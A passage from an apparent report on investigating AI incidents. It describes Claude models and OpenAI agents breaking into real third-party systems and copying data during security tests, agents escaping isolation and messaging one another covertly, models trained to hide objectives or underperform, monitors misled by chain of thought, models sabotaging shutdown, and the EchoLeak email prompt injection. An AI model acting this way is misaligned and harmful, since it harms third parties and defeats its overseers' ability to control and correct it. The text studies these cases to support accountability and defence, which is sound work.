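Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public information shows that an attacker could place the malicious input in an inbox and that the scaffolding did not filter it, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Making the model better at telling users' requests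 from other text would help only in the first case. Activity logs and written reasoning might settle the question, but Microsoft did not publish them.

A model's written reasoning is valuable but fallible evidence of why it acted as it did. OpenAI's models have written out plans to cheat on a test before cheating, but a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. Penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can also teach it to hide the behaviour. Only experiments in which the true cause is known can measure how accurately investigators identify the causes of failures from such records. Some records may not exist when investigators ask for them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing.

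Unlike the aviation scheme, the framework has no separate level for supervision or management, and this gap matters for accountability. Investigators may learn from the change log that someone removed a restriction on deletions, but not who approved the change or what the approver had been told about the risk. They would have to get that from the company's decision records and staff. If the technical records include the exact version of the agent and its original inputs, investigators can change one factor, such as the wording of the user's request, and run the agent again many times. This is like setting a variable in a structural model, except that investigators observe the agent's actual behaviour instead of relying on an assumed equation.

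## Controlled experiments in which the true cause is known

Researchers measure how often a method of investigation finds the true cause by testing it on failures whose cause they know in advance or have agreed on. Some plant a fault in a system that otherwise works. Others have experts read the record of a failed run and mark the error that decided the outcome. In both cases, the researchers then give the record to an investigator, usually another language model, and count how often it identifies the planted fault or the marked error.

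### The Who&When benchmark

Much of this work builds on Who&When, a benchmark (a shared set of test cases) that Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It consists of 184 logs of teams of AI agents failing at tasks such as answering a question from information on the web. Software assembled the team in 126 cases, and engineers designed it by hand in the other 58. Experts read each log and agreed on which agent was responsible and which step was decisive.

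An agent's error is "decisive" if the task would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step, with everything before it unchanged and the team continuing from there. This definition is close to the but-for test. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. The experts judged from the log what would have happened after a correction, without rerunning the teams.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to language models, the best results were 53.5 per cent for naming the right agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the right step. The step is harder to guess because a log can have dozens of steps, while a team has a handful of agents. It is also harder to recognise. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page. The agents spent later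 steps trying to recover, went off course again and failed the task. The correct answer is step 12, but that click looks unremarkable in the log, while the failed attempts to recover look like errors. An investigator who picks one of those attempts gets the step wrong but may still name the right agent.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues designed the SOAP method to correct for this. An open language model reads the log, and SOAP scores each step by how far the model's internal representation of it departs from the usual pattern. SOAP then raises a step's score if suspicious later steps depend on it. It estimates this dependence from how heavily the model draws on the earlier step when processing the later ones. Suppose the wrong click scores 3, the final recovery attempt scores 4, and the steps that depend on the click average 4. If SOAP adds half that average, the click rises to 5 and overtakes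 the final attempt, which has no later steps to raise its score.

SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6 per cent of its test logs from automatically assembled teams and 34.5 per cent of those from hand-built ones. Both are large improvements on 14.2 per cent. An outside investigator could also use the method without access to the model that failed. But only half the logs were available for testing, so the figure for hand-built teams is 10 logs out of 29, and one log more or less would change it by over three percentage points.

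### Planted and natural errors

Planting an error gives researchers many more cases and removes the need for an expert's opinion about the cause. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen point, inserted an error and let the agents continue, which produced 12,326 failed runs. The earlier *AgenTracer* also planted errors, but it regenerated the whole run, according to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026). Without an exact replay, the part before the error could come out differently, so the error might not be the only thing that changed.

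In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own method on both kinds of failure. ReCast learns to recognise decisive steps from a language model's internal activity as the model reads the log. The table gives the percentage of logs in which each method ranked the labelled step first. CHIEF, an earlier method, uses a language model to build a graph of causes from the log.

| Method | Who&When, automatically assembled teams | Who&When, hand-built teams | Who&When Pro, planted errors |
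|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4 | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 | 63.6 |
| CHIEF | 39.8 | 24.1 | Not tested |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 91.4 |

The 91.4 per cent is not a fair guide to performance on real failures. Runs in Who&When Pro average only 7.5 steps, which makes guessing easier. Jin and colleagues also trained ReCast on most of the planted set before testing it on the rest, so it may have learned traces of how the errors were inserted. GPT-5.6 Luna had no such training, but its score was also roughly twice as high on planted failures as on natural ones. Easier guessing does not explain this increase, because Luna covered 51 per cent of the distance between a random guess and a perfect score on the planted failures, compared with about 19 and 14 per cent on the natural ones. The comparison is rough because the tasks also differ, but planted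 errors plausibly stand out more, since a natural error is one that seemed reasonable to the agent at the time.

### Missing and unread evidence

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that these omissions make a reliable answer impossible in at least 21 per cent of the cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs, with the agents' full inputs and the settings and a working copy of each system. A language model that could search these records identified the right step in 30 per cent of cases and the right agent in 66 per cent. When they removed the inputs and settings, the figures fell to 17 and 54 per cent. Since the model and the failures were the same both times, this is good evidence that better record-keeping improves diagnosis, at least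 for developers with access to the whole system.

Complete records can also be too long to read properly. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs on tasks that included software engineering, scientific research and security. The median record was 286,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). People labelled each run with its first consequential error, using categories that cover faults in the model, scaffolding, environment and grading software. Raj and colleagues found that language models tend to settle early on a plausible cause and leave much of the record unread. Their remedy, Continual Search, asks the model for a diagnosis, then prompts it three more times to challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it has not examined.

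They scored the results with F1, which penalises both missed and false findings and has a maximum of 1. Continual Search raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608, whereas asking the model to reconsider raised it only to 0.479. With GPT-5.5, both prompts raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so the instruction to look for new evidence helped more than asking for reconsideration with only one of the two models. It also brought Opus no gain on the largest third of the records.

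Raj and colleagues compared costs on another benchmark, TRAIL, which has 148 logs with a median length of 100,000 tokens. The figures below are for Opus 4.8 alone, except those for the panel, which also included three other models.

| Approach on TRAIL | Weighted F1 | Cost per log |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.482 | $1.59 |
| Four independent readings, majority vote | 0.430 | $6.52 |
| Panel of four different models | 0.431 | $4.73 |
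| Continual Search | 0.543 | $3.43 |

Gathering more opinions made the diagnosis worse, while having the model read more improved it. On the short Who&When logs, however, Continual Search lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437. The model had already read nearly everything, and Raj and colleagues think that further prompting led it to abandon correct answers.

Extra reading helped most when the test itself was faulty, for example when the grader did not match the instructions. Opus had found 5 per cent of these defects after one reading and half after one more prompt, with no false alarms. An investigator who stopped after the first reading would usually have missed the fault in the test and blamed something else.

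### Changing the suspected cause and rerunning

All of these methods infer the cause from a finished log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a log alone cannot distinguish a cause from something that accompanied the failure. They cite a study of 150 runs in which agents often failed to verify their work even when they succeeded. Finding that an agent skipped a check in a failed run therefore does not show that the omission contributed to the failure.

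Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, test the suspected cause instead. A language model reads the log and proposes where the run went wrong. DoVer then restores the system to that point, edits the plan or message there and lets the agents continue. On two sets of web-based tasks, this turned 18 to 28 per cent of the failures into successes. It confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 per cent of the proposed causes and left the rest unresolved. The method needs detailed logs and a way to restore the system partway through a run, and Ma and colleagues found that adding this to existing systems took considerable work.

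Rerunning has so far added little to accuracy on the benchmarks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of correct steps from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or six more logs out of 220. The score may understate the value of rerunning, because the answer key is still an expert's reading of the log, and a rerun that correctly contradicted the expert would count as a mistake.

A successful rerun doesn't always show that the edited step caused the failure. An agent's results can vary by chance, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out. If a team would succeed in 3 out of 10 unedited reruns, one success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit helped. A message that corrects one step can also contain a hint that would have rescued the run at any step. REFLECT, another method in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's survey, guards against this by also trying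 an empty correction and a correction at the wrong step.

A restored system may also differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points, restored five copies of each and continued with a fixed set of actions. The copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail, and saving it as well removed every difference. Comparing copies with one another is therefore not enough to show that they match the original. The final result of the task never changed, and no language model took part, so the experiment does not show that anyone has blamed the wrong step because of such a mismatch. Pakhomov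 and Nijkamp found no report of how closely restored runs matched the originals for any of the rerun methods they reviewed.

### Disagreement about the decisive step

Expert labels are less certain than the scores suggest. Chen and colleagues measured their annotators' agreement before the annotators discussed the cases. It was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

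*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experienced engineers independently went through 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to start by searching the web and saw an error when they started by writing code, which another analyst thought acceptable. As in Halpern's account of causation, the answer depended on what the investigator regarded as normal. The figures probably exaggerate the disagreement over serious errors, because the engineers could mark as many steps as they liked, including minor ones. Each log from a hand-built team took about 31 minutes per person.

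In and colleagues conclude that language models have looked poor at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. They ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them and measured how closely a model's ranking matched, with 1 as a perfect match. On the logs from hand-built teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On the shorter logs from automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31. The models do much better than chance, but a score of 0.44 leaves plenty of error that the choice of benchmark does not explain.

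People agree far more when the question is broader. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators decided whether a failure on a software task was due to the agent's error or a defect in the task. Their agreement was 0.929 on a similar scale, and the best automated judge's agreement with them was 0.833. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's errors to the task.

Some disagreement comes from the definition used. When another component was responsible for catching a mistake and could still have corrected it, Chen and colleagues place the failure where that component missed the mistake, rather than at the earliest decisive error. Suppose that in the run with the wrong click, a supervising agent was supposed to check each page and overlooked the problem at step 14. The Who&When definition places the failure at step 12 with the browsing agent, while Chen and colleagues' definition places it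 at step 14 with the supervisor. Both errors are but-for causes if correcting either would have saved the task, and Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same run. If two companies supplied the two agents, the choice of definition would determine to which company the method attributed the failure.

### Blind audits of a concealed objective

Sometimes investigators need to explain bad behavior that recurs across many conversations and can't be traced to a single step. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find the cause of such behavior. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They invented 52 biases for these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain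 chocolate, and described them in made-up documents that they added to the training data. They then trained the model to exploit the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

The three teams that had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that define it, all found the objective. Their techniques included searching the data, examining the model's internal features and provoking it into revealing itself. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find the objective. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, so skill or luck could also explain the result. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the exercise also doesn't show how much each contributed. The data may have been unusually helpful because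 it contained documents that spelled out the biases, and a real developer would rarely have written down the cause of an unintended behaviour.

Later exercises had more mixed results. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues tested an AI investigator on the same model. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent pooled findings from many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it will not admit to. An AI investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts, although tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped. Models that had learned the behaviour from made-up documents, as in Marks and colleagues' exercise, were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

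In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one group train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. A second group could not reliably identify the underperforming models, even with access to the models' internals. Training the models further on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well, which would lead to false accusations. Together, these exercises suggest that outside investigators should ask for the weights, the training data and permission to retrain the model. The evidence is thin, since the exercises differ in their models, tasks and investigators.

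In these exercises, the correct answer is always a step, a component or a trained behaviour, because that is what the researchers labelled or planted. None of the cases includes a manager who cut testing short or a supplier who ignored a warning, so nobody has measured how well any of these methods would identify the people responsible for a failure.

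## Rerunning a model to find why it misbehaved

After a real incident, investigators have no known cause to check their explanation against. If they still have the model and its transcript, they can change a suspected cause and run the model again, much as DoVer does with benchmark failures. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls this kind of inquiry "model forensics". A harmful action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned, in the sense of knowingly acting against its developer's intentions, because the model may have had an innocent reason. The remedy depends on why the model acted, since a simple filter may stop a mistake, but a model that is trying to evade its developer will get round the filter too.

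In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a detailed investigation of this type into four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The prompts did not limit where the model could search, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

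| Model | What it did | How it described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated party's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied and altered user data | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
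| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's system and read personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget, having tried eight times to give up |

Anthropic had already described the first three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That report called them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs the test). The models had relied on a false statement in their instructions, and in their chains of thought they described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it realised its target was real. The later investigation undermined both conclusions.

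### What the models wrote and how they answered questions

Anthropic's main method was to read each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that a website's defences looked like those of the real internet. One step later it noted that publishing its software there would be a real attack and wrong, then decided the internet was probably simulated. When outside security scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

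To see whether the evidence supported this reading, Anthropic showed each piece of tool output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence as real only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. For the research model, while it was testing whether the internet was real, the corresponding percentages were 66 and 31.

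This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies saw the output without the earlier context, which included the developer's statement that there was no internet access, and a model that relies on its instructions has some reason to discount signs to the contrary. The change during the run is stronger evidence, because that statement stayed the same throughout. Anthropic interrupted the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the software, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400.

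One weakness of follow-up questions is that the answers depend on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers normally and in 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent.

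In 75 per cent of samples, Opus 4.7 at first answered that it had authorisation to attack the company. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not. The research model likewise always conceded at least some bias after being asked a question that described the bias. A lawyer would object that these questions were leading. The answers show that the models could recognise the problem once somebody pointed it out, but the answers are poor evidence of what the models considered while acting.

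### Editing the evidence and resampling

Resampling does not depend on a model's account of itself. The investigator picks a point in the transcript, keeps everything before it, edits one detail and has the model continue many times. A second set of continuations starts from the unedited transcript. Then:

effect of the edit = rate of the action with the edit − rate without it

Because the model's output is partly random, rerunning it with one detail changed measures how that change affects the probability of the misbehavior across new runs. The reruns cannot establish what would have happened in the original run had only that detail been different.

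The clearest result is for Opus 4.7, which took some action against the real company in about 69 per cent of reruns from the unedited transcript. When Anthropic inserted a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate was 67 per cent, so further proof that the target was real had almost no effect. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The model acted because it assumed it had permission, an assumption it questioned in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

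The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. In continuations from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, signs that the internet was real raised the share that mentioned this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model went outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of continuations, with or without those signs. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the connection led to the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.

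A model that knew it was on the real internet and did not care would have ignored that line too. The results fit better with a model that carried on while uncertain and stopped only when no doubt remained. That is still reckless, in a sense close to Anthropic's use of the word, but it is not the same as knowingly attacking real systems.

Reminders about the limits of the task also worked, but their effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder was the last thing in its context, in 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

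The research model's decision to stop had looked reassuring in July, but it turned out to be unusual. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43 per cent. If the decisions are strongly correlated, most runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. In either case, the original transcript was misleading about how the model tends to behave, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed this.

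In another edit, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every rerun from the point where its intended target had shut down, the model gave up within four turns. The test's lack of this option therefore looks like a but-for cause of that incident, at least with high probability. The same lack may have contributed to the Opus 4.6 incident, since that model tried to abandon the task but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it.

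Resampling has several limits. The model continues from a transcript that already contains its earlier misconduct, which may encourage more of it. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulates the replies from outside systems, and language models also grade most of the results. Merely inserting text can change the result. When Anthropic added a neutral sentence to the research model's reasoning, the rate of backing off rose from 5.5 to 14 per cent. Small effects are also easy to miss. If an investigator runs 50 continuations with an edit and 50 without, and the true rate is about 45 per cent, the difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so an edit that truly changed the rate by 10 points would often appear to have no effect.

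### Internal activity and simulated replications

Anthropic also looked for differences between what the models wrote and what they represented internally. One tool describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language, and another measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of those (19 per cent) the first tool described the surroundings as real.

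That could mean the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and the 19 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often it does so. In 4 per cent of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions, the tool also described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that this description may only restate the text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. The company calls this evidence weak and inconclusive, and a forum would be unwise to base a finding of dishonesty on it.

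A few transcripts cannot show how common a behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference between the models. The percentages themselves are less informative because the automated auditor that ran the tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

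A deeper difficulty is that these tests cannot easily show how a model would behave on the real internet. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had written, correctly, that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly recognises a simulation might behave well on the real internet, or it might make the same mistake as Mythos 5. Anthropic also tested whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary programming work. It names Mythos 5 as the worst performer, with attempts in 59 per cent of runs, but its own chart shows a higher rate, 70 per cent, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

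### Looking for the cause in training

To investigate how models come to reason in a biased way, Anthropic used language models to search records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of episodes across five models. In a typical case, the model broke a rule on the grounds that the tests would not check it. In Mythos 5, the frequency of such reasoning fell from 3.4 to 2.0 per cent during training, whereas it should have risen if the rewards had been teaching it.

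One pattern resembled the incident more closely. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Many of these episodes involved tasks on mock websites, where faults sometimes made the intended solution impossible. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

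Anthropic concluded that it had not found a single root cause. This does not rule out the training process as a cause. A steady or falling rate could mean that training failed to remove a tendency the model already had, and a search finds only the kinds of behaviour that its classifiers describe. Anthropic is also unsure how the mild forms relate to the severe one. Biased reasoning does not seem to be enough to explain why Mythos 5 stood out. On a separate test of such reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 where higher is worse, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, which took severely harmful actions in only 21 to 39 per cent of runs in the replication.

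People's decisions can contribute to a model's misbehaviour even when no root cause is found. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The other left out these exercises, which staff suspected made the model lazy, and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation, but employees found it much more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

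Anthropic has some experimental support for this. It took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained a branch with more exercises of this type. The branch averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This applies a but-for test to training, and it is much better evidence than a search of old records. However, the comparison covers 12 simulated scenarios, and Anthropic does not report testing the branch on the original incident. For a forum, the most useful finding in the assessment may be the decision between the two versions, because people made it by weighing a known, if uncertain, risk against convenience.

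### How the attribution changed

By September, Anthropic had attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The new conclusion has some credibility because it was less favourable to the company. But Anthropic chose which edits to test and how to grade them. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

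Accounts differed in how much weight they gave the models' conduct. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called the incidents "a problem in the evaluation supply chain", since one partner had built all four tests. This is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion. The harm would have been avoided if the connection had been closed, or if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that their targets were real. The open connection and the models' failure to stop are both but-for causes, though Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate one. The two causes suggest different remedies by different parties.

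Rerunning the model can reveal little about the configuration error. In July Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with its partner, and accepted that either company could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs. To decide who should have done so, a forum would need the contract, the messages between the two companies and access to the people who wrote them.

### Apparent resistance to shutdown

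Reruns can also make a model's behaviour look less sinister. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes an investigation by Google DeepMind's interpretability team into a simpler explanation, that the instructions conflicted. The model had to finish the problems, but partway through it learned that asking for the next one would shut it down.

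The team rebuilt the test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. It counted only an immediate request for the next problem as compliance, so a model that looked around first counted as non-compliant. This measure was stricter than Palisade's, which counted successful sabotage.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
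| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Gemini's reasoning fitted the same explanation, since in a third of the non-compliant runs without advance instruction it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

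The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against an innate drive to survive, because a model with such a drive should resist shutdown even when it has nothing left to do. The effect of the clarified instructions is less conclusive. They changed both the order of priorities and the explanation of how to comply, so the experiment does not show which one mattered. A firm instruction can also override a motive without removing it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this and do not rule out a mild preference for survival. They claim only that the environment is too noisy to reveal one.

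In Palisade's own follow-up, clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown without eliminating it. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than the team's own. A critic who commented on the analysis objected that the worry had always been that a model with almost any goal will notice that being shut down gets in the way, not that it has an innate survival drive. The critic added that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut of this kind. One of the researchers replied that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because a user can limit the prompted goal in plain language.

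Both sides accept that the models were trying to finish the task. They disagree about how dangerous that is, and more reruns of the same test would not settle the dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this supports predictions that future systems will do so with catastrophic results. The more modest lesson for an inquiry into a real failure is that whoever wrote the instructions may be among its causes. The DeepMind team thinks the behaviour is better evidence of a risk of accidents than of misalignment.

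### Model explanations as evidence

Anthropic trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is a reasonable starting point. In its chain of thought, Opus 4.7 stated a belief that it had permission, and that belief turned out to drive its actions. But written reasoning is an incomplete record, and it may become less useful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

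A false explanation can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic tested whether one of its language-model monitors would have detected the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the chain of thought, it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the repeated claims about a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. With only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Human investigators made a similar mistake in July. A sensible precaution is to have one reader review the actions without the model's reasoning before comparing the two.

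Many AI systems, such as the lending model in the earlier example, do not write out any reasoning, so investigators often use a post-hoc explanation method, a separate procedure that estimates which inputs influenced a decision. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that these explanations can change sharply when an input changes slightly, even if the decision stays the same. The explanations also only approximate the model, which is a serious defect when someone uses them to contest a decision.

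Two such methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone who has a low income or high debts, and the applicant has both. A method that changes one input at a time finds that neither matters, since she would still be refused if only one were corrected. A method based on the Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to each. If the bank could choose its method after seeing the results, it could tell her either that her income made no difference or that it counted for half. An investigator should therefore name the method in advance and explain what it measures.

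### Why the exact version matters

Rerunning depends on having the model that misbehaved. Anthropic put several models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan and recorded how often each declined to take the next step. Mythos 5 declined in about 23 per cent of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 per cent and Opus 5 in all of them. An investigator who had only the newer models might have concluded that the original run was a rare event. At the equivalent point in the research model's transcript, the research model and Opus 5 almost never declined, but Mythos 5.1 declined about three times out of four. A substitute can therefore mislead in either direction, and newer models do not always behave better.

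A rerun also depends on the test environment. The DeepMind team had to reconstruct Palisade's test because the code was not yet public, and it compared its results with Palisade's transcripts to check that the models behaved the same way. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can read the evidence, but they cannot repeat the reruns unless they can run the same model with the same settings.

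METR has asked for this kind of access as a general rule. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the deepest inquiries, METR also recommends ablation, in which developers retrain a model without part of its data to see what that part contributed. Only the developer, or someone with its permission, can do this. Developers do not always grant even the more basic access. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* complains that the outside investigators of a similar incident at OpenAI could not use the model responsible for 95 per cent of the activity.

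## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of outside investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. Two METR researchers wrote the investigation with one from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies risks from AI. The two accounts overlap enough to show what outsiders can add to a company's version of events and where their access was limited.

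The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of text that proves it has broken into the target program. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended to isolate each one from the others and from the internet. On 8 July, some agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents also reached the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to enter its systems and copy private data and code.

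An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. Both ran without the full safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, because the company wanted to measure their full capabilities.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

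Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems, where agents were carrying out a separate intrusion. While investigating the alert on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own inquiry. Nine days had passed since the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, and making the connection took evidence from both companies. OpenAI told the public the next day.

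### OpenAI's account of its own failures

The most useful part of OpenAI's report for accountability concerns the warnings that staff received before the attack.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes none |
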